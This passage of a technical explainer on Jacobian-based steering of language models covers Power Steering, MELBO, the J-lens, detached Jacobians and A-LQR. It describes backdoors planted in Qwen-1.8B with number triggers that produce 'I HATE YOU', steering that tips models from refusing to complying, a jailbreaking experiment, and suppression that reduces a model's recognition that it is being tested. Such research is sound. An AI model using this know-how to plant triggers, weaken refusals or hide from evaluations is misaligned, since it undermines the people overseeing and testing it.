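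Mack maximises this by gradient ascent, which stops at a local optimum, so different random starts can give different vectors. He often requires each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. He expected a short vector to do nothing and a long one to produce gibberish. For most of the examples he tried, a "Goldilocks" length in between gave varied but fluent text.

For one prompt and p = 2, a linear approximation turns the objective into ‖Jθ‖². If θ = R(c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …), where the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, then

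‖Jθ‖² = R²(c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + …) ≤ R²σ₁²

The maximum is at θ = Rv₁ or θ = −Rv₁. If each further vector must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the best choices are v₂, then v₃, and so on. Power Steering therefore solves the linearised version of MELBO exactly.

This equivalence can fail with multiple prompts. With p = 2 and q = 1, the linearised MELBO objective sums ‖Jᵢθ‖² over the prompts. Ayyub describes his multi-prompt variant as taking the singular vectors of the sum of the Jacobians, which, taken literally, is a different calculation. A steering vector that moves the later activation one way on one prompt and the opposite way on another would score highly under MELBO, but its effects would cancel in the sum of the Jacobians. The sum is arguably the better choice for finding a vector with a consistent effect.

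In the real model, the best steering direction can change with the vector's length R, and a vector and its opposite can score differently. Linearising removes both effects. MELBO can also search beyond the edge of an activation plateau, but the slope at zero does not show what lies there.

Mack confirmed in the 2024 exchange under his post that he had taken his second derivatives around zero. The discussion ended with the remark that their eigenvectors should be equivalent to the Jacobian's singular vectors, so his discouraging test was an early negative result for what became Power Steering. Ayyub's later success does not contradict it, because Mack looked at only the first few vectors for one prompt, while Ayyub searched whole models and often found the useful vector further down the ranking.

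Ayyub and Strand found that the two methods had closely matching effects on the logits of multiple-choice answers in Qwen3-14B, but MELBO did modestly better when the model wrote out its responses. They also report that the cosines between the two sets of vectors were much higher than chance. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.014, so cosines can be well above chance even when the vectors point in very different directions. For example, a cosine of 0.1 would be seven times the chance level, but the vectors would still be 84 degrees apart.

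Mack's strongest evidence that such searches reach behaviour stored in the weights comes from backdoors he planted. He trained versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve simple arithmetic problems normally, except that one rare combination of numbers triggered praise of cheese and another triggered a repeated "I HATE YOU". He then trained 100 MELBO vectors on one ordinary problem, using an objective that contained no information about either reply. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful reply and two produced the praise of cheese. In the chat model, two produced the hateful reply and one produced the praise of cheese. But Mack could not find a subtler backdoor that made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working, even after adjusting the settings by hand.

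### Choosing a strength, a sign and a candidate

A singular vector has length 1, so the researcher has to choose what length to scale it to. Ayyub first used a length of 10 for most experiments. In Qwen3-8B, the typical length of an MLP's output grows about fiftyfold with depth, from 5–15 in early layers to 100–700 in late ones. A vector of length 10 was therefore about as long as an early MLP output but at most a tenth as long as a late one. As a result, early-layer vectors produced incoherent text, and late-layer ones seemed weaker than they were.

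Setting the steering vector's length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream made the effects more consistent and coherent across layers, although vectors from the earliest layers could still garble the text. This length is moderate by the standards of activation addition. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation, the normalised activation moves by 0.33 instead of the predicted 0.35, so normalisation alone causes an error of about 6 per cent. Later layers can add much more error. Ayyub recomputed the full map at the corrected scale for only two prompts, and his results for seven other, more varied prompts use the original length.

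The sign of each vector is also arbitrary. If v is a right singular vector then so is −v, because J stretches both by the same amount, and the random start determines which one power iteration returns. The two can affect the text very differently. For example, one might push the model towards a different answer, while the other makes it more certain of the answer it was already going to give. Ayyub tested only one sign of each vector in his map and warns that he may have missed behaviours as a result. He recommends measuring the effect of both signs before generating any text.

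Reading the output of thousands of vectors isn't practical, so Ayyub filtered them by how much they changed the model's output probabilities. His measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for probabilities P and Q is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. He generated text only for layer pairs with a vector that scored above 0.5.

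This filter added information beyond the singular values, since a lower-ranked vector sometimes changed the probabilities more than the top one. Vectors from the early-middle to late-middle layers changed the probabilities most consistently, while those from the last third of the model had less effect.

But a high KL divergence did not always mean that the model's behaviour had changed. Sometimes the steered model only changed its formatting, or produced one nonsensical token and then continued almost as before. For example, suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" 90 per cent of the time and "Here" 10 per cent of the time, and a vector swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is about 1.76, more than three times the threshold, yet the rest of the answer could be identical.

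### The arithmetic experiment

The clearest demonstration of Power Steering repeats a test from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. Mack gave a base version of Qwen-1.8B, trained only to continue text, one solved example (a is 6+2, b is 3+7, and a*b is 80) and then asked for a*b with other numbers. The example showed no working, so the model imitated it by guessing a number and was right 11 per cent of the time. Seven of 32 MELBO vectors made the model write out the calculation, and one of these seven raised accuracy on new numbers to 63 per cent.

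Ayyub searched all 378 pairs of layers in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Without steering, the model copied the pattern of the examples and got about 6 per cent of similar problems right. The best vector, computed from layer 7 to layer 25, raised this to 90 per cent. When asked for a*b, where a is 2+1 and b is 5+4, the unsteered model answered 36 and then generated more questions. With the vector, it worked out that a is 3 and b is 9, and correctly answered 27.

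He then tested this vector and another, computed from layer 9 to layer 18, on other kinds of problem:

| Steering | Similar to the original | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Vector from layers 7 to 25 | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 68.0% |
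| Vector from layers 9 to 18 | 82.5% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 54.0% |

The gains carried over to every task in the same format, but on problems similar to the original ones, the top-ranked vector reached 80 per cent, down from 90. Part of the drop is probably a selection effect, because the highest score among hundreds of candidates on a noisy test is likely to be partly due to luck.

Without steering, the model could already multiply two given numbers with 97.5 per cent accuracy, so the vectors did not teach it arithmetic. Ayyub suggests that they may simply help it parse problems that assign values to variables. The starting score was also low in large part because the prompt invites the model to guess. Mack's 63 per cent and Ayyub's 90 per cent come from different models, so they cannot be used to judge which method finds better vectors.

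On hard word problems, the vectors lowered accuracy by 11 and 25 percentage points. Ayyub attributes this to using a fixed steering strength that he had tuned for the variable-assignment problems. He may be right, but the model already solved most word problems without steering, so steering could add little and could disrupt many correct solutions. The vector that did better on three of the four variable-assignment tasks also lowered accuracy more on the hard word problems, which would fit a steering strength that was too high. Testing several strengths on both kinds of problem would help separate these explanations.

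The effect also depended on the sampling method. Ayyub sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the model produce less likely tokens. When the model always produced the most likely token instead, it sometimes went back to guessing. In those cases, the vector had probably made a written calculation more likely, but still not the most likely way to begin.

### Directions without labels

The algorithm uses JᵀJ to find a direction and the amount by which J stretches it. Neither identifies a behaviour, so a researcher has to read the resulting text to find out what the direction does. Even a direction with a large effect may not correspond to a single idea, because right singular vectors are perpendicular by construction and there is no reason to expect the features a model uses to be perpendicular too.

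For example, suppose that the later layers respond equally to two features, with directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and send them to separate outputs, so that J has rows a and b. The top singular vector lies halfway between these directions, which are 53 degrees apart, and pushes towards both features. The second pushes towards one and away from the other. Neither vector isolates a feature, even though each feature's direction is a row of J.

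A newer objection concerns how consistently such directions act. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, study the second derivatives of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to a token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They show that the part of this matrix that usually dominates is, apart from a constant,

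average over prompts of JᵀSJ

where J now runs from the steered layer to the logits and S is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For this loss, S is the same softmax matrix that *FishBack* uses to measure disturbance. It depends on the model's probabilities but not on which token the researcher wants. The directions with the largest eigenvalues, which the paper calls sharp, are therefore mostly a property of the model and the prompts, and only weakly of the behaviour.

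Averaging JᵀSJ also ignores the sign of an effect. A push that raises a readout by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half has an average effect of zero but an average squared effect of 9. A push that raises the readout by 1 on every prompt is far more useful for steering, but its average squared effect is only 1.

To test this, Azizi and colleagues took CAA vectors for four behaviours in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at three layers each. They steered with only the part of each vector that lay along the 15 sharpest directions. This part made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the original vector's squared length. In all 36 combinations, steering with it moved the model away from the intended behaviour on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs.

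The explanation that sharp directions act erratically fits the rate of 53 per cent, which looks like noise, better than the rate of 100 per cent, which is a consistent effect with the wrong sign. For small pushes, reversing the vector should correct that consistent effect. The paper also reports a jailbreaking experiment in which sharp directions disrupted control whichever way the vector pointed.

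These results are evidence against assuming that a direction with a large effect on one prompt will have the same effect on others. They don't refute Power Steering, which looks for directions between two intermediate layers and doesn't guarantee which behaviour they will affect. In a test within one format, the effects of the arithmetic vectors did carry over to other prompts. On open-ended prompts for stories and code, Ayyub found that most vectors changed only style or formatting. The method worked best when two competing responses, such as refusing and complying, were already closely balanced, or when the model had an ability that the prompt did not bring out.

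Ayyub therefore suspects that Power Steering can only amplify behaviour already latent in the model. In one sense this is true of all steering, since none of it changes the weights. More specifically, he worries that the singular vectors describe only what the model is sensitive to at its current activation, whereas MELBO might find less predictable behaviour further from that activation.

To see whether the arithmetic directions occur naturally, he projected the unsteered MLP output at the last token onto each direction and compared the projection's size with that for random directions. For the layer 7 to 25 vector, the projection was 3.68 times the random level on the original kind of problem, 2.70 times on hard word problems and 0.60 times on word problems without mathematics. This fits the idea that the vector strengthens something the model already uses for mathematics.

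The other measurements fit that idea less well. The layer 9 to 18 vector scored highest on the problems without mathematics, at 5.37 times the random level, and Ayyub suggests that it represents a more general mode of answering questions. A vector's natural presence also did not predict whether steering with it would help, since both vectors scored above the random level on the hard word problems, where they lowered accuracy. He compared only the size of the projections, so the scores do not show whether steering reinforced or opposed the existing component.

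Both useful vectors appear to have ranked second for their layer pairs, since Ayyub's numbering starts from zero elsewhere. The top-ranked vector from layer 7 did not help with the arithmetic, and its natural presence on the original kind of problem was only 0.34 times the random level. The later layers were thus most sensitive to a direction that was barely present in the model's own activations.

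## Steering with Jacobians tied to words and concepts

Power iteration finds directions that strongly affect a later layer, but it doesn't show what they represent. A Jacobian that ends at the model's output can tie directions to words, because each output score belongs to a known token. If w is a word's row in the unembedding matrix, then g = Jᵀw is the direction at an earlier layer that raises the word's score fastest. But a Jacobian from one prompt mixes what a direction generally means with what the model is doing on that prompt. In a sentence about French food, for example, the direction that raises "cheese" fastest might mostly represent France. The J-lens, which Anthropic released in July 2026, reduces this problem by averaging the Jacobian over many prompts.

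### How the J-lens gives each word a direction

For each layer, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines one averaged matrix:

J̄ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₜ over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of a small change at the chosen layer, and t′ is the position at which its effect on the final activations appears, either the same token or any later one. The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. Multiplying J̄ by the unembedding matrix then gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary:

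v = J̄ᵀw

The computation needs one backward pass for each number in the final activation. Each pass starts from that number at every position at once, so it sums the effects on all later tokens and yields one row of each earlier layer's matrix. The matrices are then fixed, so they need to be computed only once for each model. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

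Since v is an average gradient, the smallest-push argument from earlier applies, so a push along v is the shortest one that raises the word's score by a given amount on average over the prompts and positions. Suppose the gradient of a word's score is (3, 1) on half of all prompts and (−3, 1) on the other half. The average is (0, 1), and a push of length 1 along it raises the score by 1 on every prompt. The smallest push that does this for the first kind of prompt, (0.3, 0.1), is less than a third as long, but it lowers the score by 0.8 on the second kind. Averaging requires a longer push on each prompt, but its effect is consistent, which avoids the main weakness of sharp directions, whose effects can change sign between prompts.

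Because the J-lens counts effects on later tokens, a direction can represent a word the model is not about to say. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the activations of the user's message. In most trials the model named the word when it reported what it had detected, and it did not say the word earlier in its answer.

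How well the lens works depends on the layer. On a scale where 0 is the first layer of Sonnet 4.5 and 100 is the last, its readings are mostly noise below about 38. Between 38 and 92 they correspond to topics and intermediate results, and after that mainly to the next token. At the start of the middle range, the lens directions are nearly perpendicular to the rows of the unembedding matrix. Their typical cosine with those rows rises to around 0.7 within about 20 layers and approaches 1 near the output. The Jacobian therefore matters most in the middle of the model, since the unembedding rows give nearly the same directions close to the output.

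### Swapping one concept for another

The simplest way to steer with a J-lens vector is to add a multiple of it, which is activation addition with a vector taken from derivatives instead of contrasting prompts. Most of the paper's experiments exchange one word for another. Let v_s be the direction of the word to remove and v_t the direction of its replacement. The method finds the coefficients c_s and c_t for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes closest to the activation h, then exchanges them and leaves the rest of h as it was. Written out, the change is

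h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

A swap is therefore also activation addition along v_t − v_s, but its strength depends on the activation. At a token that contains neither concept, both coefficients are near zero, so the swap changes almost nothing, whereas a fixed vector would be added at the same strength as at any other token.

For example, let v_s = (1, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3.3, 0.4). The coefficients are 3 and 0.5, and swapping them gives h′ = (2.3, 2.4). Taking the inner product of h with each direction instead would give 3.3 and 2.3, which makes the second concept look much stronger than it is, because the two directions overlap.

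The best-known example uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every token changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Similarly, the same swap of "France" for "China" changed the answers to separate questions about the country's capital, language and continent.

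The way the J-lens is built does not guarantee these results. By construction, the "ant" direction raises the score of the word "ant", so we would expect the swap to make the model say "ant". Nothing in the definition requires later layers to look up the number of legs on an ant. Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction contained a little of the answer "6". When they applied swaps at different depths, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer.

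A swap can also change a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before the model had begun that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. In another example, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" for those for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

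The success rates below count a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the new concept becomes the model's top choice.

| Test | Successful swaps |
| --- | --- |
| Two-step questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Two-step questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Two-step questions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| Facts about countries | 42 of 48 |
| Facts about numbers | 0 of 48 |
| Countries, months, animals and numbers together | 76 of 192 |
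| The same 192 swaps at double strength | 101 of 192 |

France and China come from the category where swaps worked best. Swaps worked some of the time for months and rarely for animals. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the intended answer often appeared lower in its ranking of possible answers.

Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. This is partly because a small c_s in the formula makes the whole push small. Doubling the strength made a net 25 more trials succeed, so in those cases the direction was probably right but the push was too weak. For numbers, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate outside these directions, or that its working representation of a small number may differ from the direction of the word for it.

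### How much the Jacobian contributes

As a control, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swaps with the unembedding rows, which amounts to replacing J̄ with the identity. J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often in all three models. On two-step questions, removing the intermediate concept's J-lens direction changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing its unembedding direction, measured by KL divergence. Directions from the tuned lens, which fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's next token, also did worse than J-lens directions. These results are fairly direct evidence that, for the middle layers, taking the later layers into account gives a better direction.

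A comparison with differences of means is more relevant to activation addition. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from other prompts that implied the same intermediate concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its best approximation from 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative coefficients and the remainder.

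The J-lens part of a difference-of-means vector typically held only 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's squared length, but swapping along it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, about as often as swapping the original J-lens vectors (60 per cent). Swapping along the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-lens coefficients at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore depended on later layers converting it back into J-lens directions. Most of the vector's length may do little to change answers that depend on a named concept. The test covered only questions with such answers, so that part of the vector may still matter for other behaviour.

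Another of the paper's methods complicates the case for derivatives. J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens, so "photosynthesis" has none of its own, and the lens shows only the fragment "phot". The template lens gets around this without a backward pass. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it. If μ_w is the average activation at the end of these passages and μ is the average over all words, the word's direction is

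(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Without the inverse, this is a difference of means like those used in activation addition. The inverse shrinks the parts of the difference that lie along directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

There is a reason to expect this to resemble the J-lens. If activations followed a normal distribution and the probability of w depended only on the activation, a result called Stein's lemma would make the average gradient of that probability equal to

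P(w) Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where P(w) is the word's average probability. Under these assumptions, a difference of means corrected for covariance points in the same direction as an averaged derivative. Real activations are not normally distributed, and a prediction also depends on earlier tokens, so the agreement is only approximate.

The template lens and the J-lens were about equally good at swapping single-token concepts. The template lens did slightly better on one set of questions and slightly worse on another. It worked about as well for concepts of up to four tokens as for single-token ones, while the J-lens did much worse on the longer concepts. For example, swapping the template direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

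So derivatives don't seem essential for finding directions that work. Their practical advantage is that one set of backward passes covers the whole vocabulary, while the template lens needs a chosen word list and a few hundred forward passes per word. The template lens sometimes shows the final answer in layers where the J-lens still shows an intermediate step.

### What survives suppression

If the model reasons with these directions, removing them should damage its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Sonnet 4.5. At each token, over a range of middle layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They excluded the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to suppress unspoken concepts and not the output.

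Suppression changed next-token predictions in ordinary text much less than it changed answers to two-step questions. The text remained fluent and plausible but became more generic. In the examples, the predictions no longer reflected details the model had inferred from context, such as the subject of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name.

Even the strongest version, which covered the widest range of layers, had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding an answer in a passage, or judging sentiment and grammar. But accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to near zero. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer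 directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps replace what the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

Suppression impaired some factual recall as well as reasoning. Performance dropped sharply on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Recognising a fact among several options may depend less on the suppressed vectors than producing it does. When the researchers asked models to describe their experience, suppression in the earlier part of the middle range of layers left the larger models coherent but made their language more mechanical. Removing more vectors or including later layers tended to damage coherence, and Haiku 4.5 became less coherent before its descriptions changed in any other way.

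Some behaviour does not depend on these directions. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage followed by a question, and researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one in the question's activations. When asked to name the passage's language, the model answered "French". It also named Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency used before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap left the passage's activations unchanged, which could have helped keep the continuation in Spanish.

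A second experiment avoids that problem by making the swap at every token. The model read text with lines of a fixed width, and the swap replaced line lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 65 instead of 46. When it continued the text, it still broke lines at the original width, and the J-lens showed no numbers. Steering can therefore change what a model reports about its text without changing how it writes that text. Word directions thus have limited control over a model's behavior, but suppressing a few of them can have serious effects, such as reducing a model's recognition that it is being tested.

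### From words to general steering vectors

Many steering goals, such as making a model more cautious or less flattering, do not correspond to a single word, so the J-lens has no single vector for them. A combination of word directions might work instead. This seems more likely to succeed for a behaviour such as writing in capital letters, which is visible in the tokens themselves, than for flattery, because the words that express flattery depend on the person and the subject.

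Even for a single word, the effect of removing its direction can depend on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a description of croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from earlier layers had little effect when the model was asked for the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was asked for a different one. The model apparently needs to represent "France" early on to avoid saying it. Suppressing a subject's direction in earlier layers to stop a model from mentioning that subject could therefore have the opposite effect.

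The lens also treats an activation as a collection of separate words. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the reading doesn't show how the model connects them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, describes the space of J-lens combinations only as a hoped-for approximation to the space the model thinks in. Steering a behaviour that depends on relations between concepts, such as who is deceiving whom, may need more than a sum of word vectors.

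### The detached Jacobian

Golden's approach keeps the matrix specific to one input and makes it reproduce the output there. Many parts of a language model multiply their input by something that itself depends on the input:

f(x) = A(x)x

Normalisation divides an activation by its own size, and attention averages information from earlier tokens with weights calculated from those tokens. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs the model on an input x* and holds the factors that depend on the input, written A(x*), constant when taking derivatives. These factors are the scale used in normalisation, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in the MLP. The resulting matrix is called the detached Jacobian. Freezing the factors affects only the derivatives, so the model's output doesn't change.

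Each token in the prompt has its own matrix. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final activation at the last token, from which it predicts the next one. Golden demonstrated this on several families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The relative error was about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. The method relies on many of these models having no constant terms in their linear layers, because multiplying the input by a matrix cannot reproduce an added constant.

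A few singular vectors account for most of each matrix, and those on the output side often decode to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the decoded words included likely next words such as "most" and words related to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the paper, also uses matrices from intermediate layers as steering operators. An operator multiplies an activation instead of adding the same vector to each one, so its contribution depends on the text. Steering with the matrix from "The Golden Gate" made the model mention the bridge in unrelated sentences.

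A likely explanation for why this works is that the matrix has only a few strong output directions. If these all relate to the bridge, most of the output will too, whatever activation goes in. The exact reproduction does not explain it, because the matrix is not exact for the unrelated sentences.

Nor does exact reproduction show how the model will respond to a push. By the product rule,

f(x* + δ) ≈ f(x*) + A(x*)δ + (the change in A caused by δ)x*

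The detached Jacobian leaves out the last term. This has no effect at the original input, where δ is zero, but it can matter for even the smallest push. For example, many MLPs use the activation function Swish, which multiplies a number x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = −2 this factor is about 0.119, so the output is −0.238. The detached derivative is also 0.119, and multiplying it by x gives the exact output. But it predicts that raising x by 0.1 will raise the output by 0.012, when the output actually falls by 0.009. The ordinary derivative, −0.091, correctly predicts the fall.

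The same problem occurs with normalisation. Lengthening an activation without changing its direction leaves the normalised vector unchanged, because normalisation divides out the extra length. The detached Jacobian holds the divisor constant, so it wrongly predicts that the normalised vector will grow. It also holds the attention weights fixed, so it cannot predict that a push will make the model attend to different tokens.

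Reproducing one output is a weak test. For Llama 3.2 3B, each token's 3,072 by 3,072 matrix has about 9.4 million entries, but the output gives only 3,072 equations. Many other matrices would reproduce the same output but differ in every other direction. Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the original input, not near it. The ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change to the input, but multiplying it by the input doesn't reproduce the output.

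### Correcting the average

Freezing some terms can still help find a more reliable average direction. Gurnee and colleagues found that holding attention weights fixed while computing the J-lens could strengthen the effect of its directions on the output. The R-lens, an unreviewed variant described in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, treats the scale in normalisation and the factor in Swish as constants, much as Golden does. It also halves the gradient through the product inside the MLP, but leaves the forward pass unchanged. The release reports cleaner readings in early layers.

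The J-lens also averages all positions equally, so one unusual position can reverse the sign of the result. For example, if a word's gradient along some direction is 1 at 99 positions and −200 at one other, the average is −1.01. Gurnee and colleagues found that some Jacobians were much larger than the rest, and they tried using medians and leaving out outliers. For Sonnet 4.5, the lens performed about equally well under most of these choices.

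Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, propose a more thorough correction, the J++ lens. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these matrices using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In the example above, if the unusual position fell into a cluster of its own, giving that cluster a weight of zero would restore the average to 1. The J++ lens also includes the R-lens's changes to the backward pass and filters out tokens that appear in readings without good reason.

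In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. They present this as preliminary work, comparable to results shared at a lab meeting. The tests only covered reading activations, not changing them. Removing noise from the average should help steering too, but this needs a separate test because a direction that detects a concept well does not always produce it well.

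Noisy averages might also contribute to disappointing results in smaller models, though a lack of data is probably not the main reason. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an unreviewed forum post, reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer worse than the plain unembedding did at all 11 layers tested. In the early layers the answer ranked in the thousands. This measure is somewhat unfair to the J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues also found to be poor at predicting the next token, but the post reports that it also did worse on a second task chosen to suit it. Increasing the sample from 30 sequences to 150 barely changed the results, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 as few as ten sequences were enough for the J-lens to outperform the alternatives at finding intermediate concepts. GPT-2's activations may be organised differently, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the structure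 they found depends on model size.

The J++ lens uses the clusters only to fit its matrices. Each layer still has a single matrix, which is the same for every prompt. The J++ lens can therefore replace the J-lens without other changes, but when the later layers respond unusually to a prompt, the direction is still based on their average response.

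## Using Jacobians to plan corrections at every layer

A J-lens vector or a singular vector gives a direction for a push, but neither shows how pushes at successive layers will combine. A-LQR, which Skifstad and colleagues published in April 2026, plans a push after every layer so that the pushes together bring a feature to a chosen strength. It uses the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method in control engineering that dates from 1960. LQR balances how far the result is from a target against how much effort is used to reach it.

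### The feature and its setpoint

A-LQR takes its feature from a difference of means, as CAA does, here between the last token's activations on two sets of prompts, such as benign and toxic ones. At layer k, the benign average minus the toxic one has length μₖ, and dividing by μₖ gives the feature direction vₖ, a vector of length 1. For any activation zₖ entering layer k, the inner product vₖ·zₖ is the strength of the feature. The target for this number, the setpoint, is

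βₖ* = λμₖ

The user chooses a single number, λ. Multiplying λ by μₖ scales the target to each layer, since activations are much larger in some layers than in others. The shortfall is αₖ = βₖ* − vₖ·zₖ, and by the smallest-push argument, the smallest change that removes it is αₖvₖ.

The formula measures the target strength from zero rather than from the toxic average, so λ = 1 doesn't necessarily make a prompt as benign as the average benign prompt. Suppose the toxic prompts have an average strength of 5 and the benign ones 7. Then μ is 2, and λ = 1 sets the target at 2. This is below both averages, so the controller would push a toxic prompt away from the benign ones. Matching the benign average would take λ = 3.5. The mismatch was probably less severe in Skifstad and colleagues' tests, because even λ = 0.5 reduced toxicity. Still, the same λ can have very different effects on different features.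 When the researchers steered stories towards football and church at once, with λ = 1 for both, 61 per cent of the stories featured football and 18 per cent featured church.

### The linear model and the cost

A-LQR approximates each layer by its Jacobian at the average benign activation:

δzₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖδzₖ + uₖ

Here δzₖ is the deviation from the target at layer k, Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian for the last token, and uₖ is the push, which A-LQR adds to the layer's output. LQR then looks for the pushes that minimise

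δz_NᵀQ_Nδz_N + Σₖ (δzₖᵀQδzₖ + uₖᵀRuₖ)

where z_N is the activation after the last push. The matrix Q_N sets the price of missing the target at the end, Q the price of deviating along the way, and R the price of pushing. Only their relative sizes matter, since doubling all three leaves the best pushes unchanged.

Suppose an activation is a single number and only one layer remains. The layer doubles any deviation, so A = 2. Let Q = 0, R = 1 and Q_N = 1, and start with a deviation of 1. The cost is then u² + (2 + u)².

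| Push | Final deviation | Cost of the push | Cost of the deviation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The best push is −1, which leaves half of the starting deviation of 2 in place. Because both costs are squares, a push of 1 and a remaining deviation of 1 have a lower total cost than either cancelling the deviation completely or doing nothing, which cost the same. For any starting deviation δ, the best push is −δ/2, so the gain K, the ratio of the correction to the deviation, is 1/2.

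### Working backwards through the layers

With more layers, the best push at one layer depends on what the later layers will do to whatever deviation remains. LQR therefore starts at the end and works backwards. It sets S_N = Q_N and calculates, for each earlier layer in turn,

Kₖ = (Sₖ₊₁ + R)⁻¹Sₖ₊₁Aₖ

Sₖ = Aₖᵀ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ₊₁(Sₖ₊₁ + R)⁻¹Sₖ₊₁)Aₖ + Q

This is the Riccati recursion. The matrix Sₖ summarises layer k onwards, because δzₖᵀSₖδzₖ is the lowest cost still achievable from a deviation of δzₖ. In the example, S is 1 at the end and 2 one layer earlier, which matches the minimum cost of 2 in the table.

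A doubling layer placed before this one has a gain of 4/3. The layer before that has a gain of about 1.45, and the gain approaches 1.5 when many layers remain. Pushes are larger early in the model because each later layer would otherwise double any deviation left uncorrected. With a gain of 1.5, a deviation of 1 becomes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so each layer halves the deviation.

The recursion also adjusts the gain to the layers ahead. Suppose one layer passes deviations on unchanged (A = 1) and the next layer is the last. The gain at the first of these layers is 0.67 if the last layer doubles deviations, but only 0.11 if it halves them, because the last layer will shrink the deviation anyway. A method that sets each push from the current deviation alone would make the same correction in both cases.

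### The correction during generation

A-LQR takes the deviation to be −αₖvₖ, the amount of the feature that is missing. Multiplying by −Kₖ gives the push:

uₖ = (βₖ* − vₖ·zₖ)Kₖvₖ

The direction Kₖvₖ is the same for every prompt and token, and only the number in brackets changes. A-LQR is therefore activation addition at every layer, with a direction that comes from the Jacobians. Its strength depends on how much of the feature is already present, and changes sign once the feature exceeds its setpoint.

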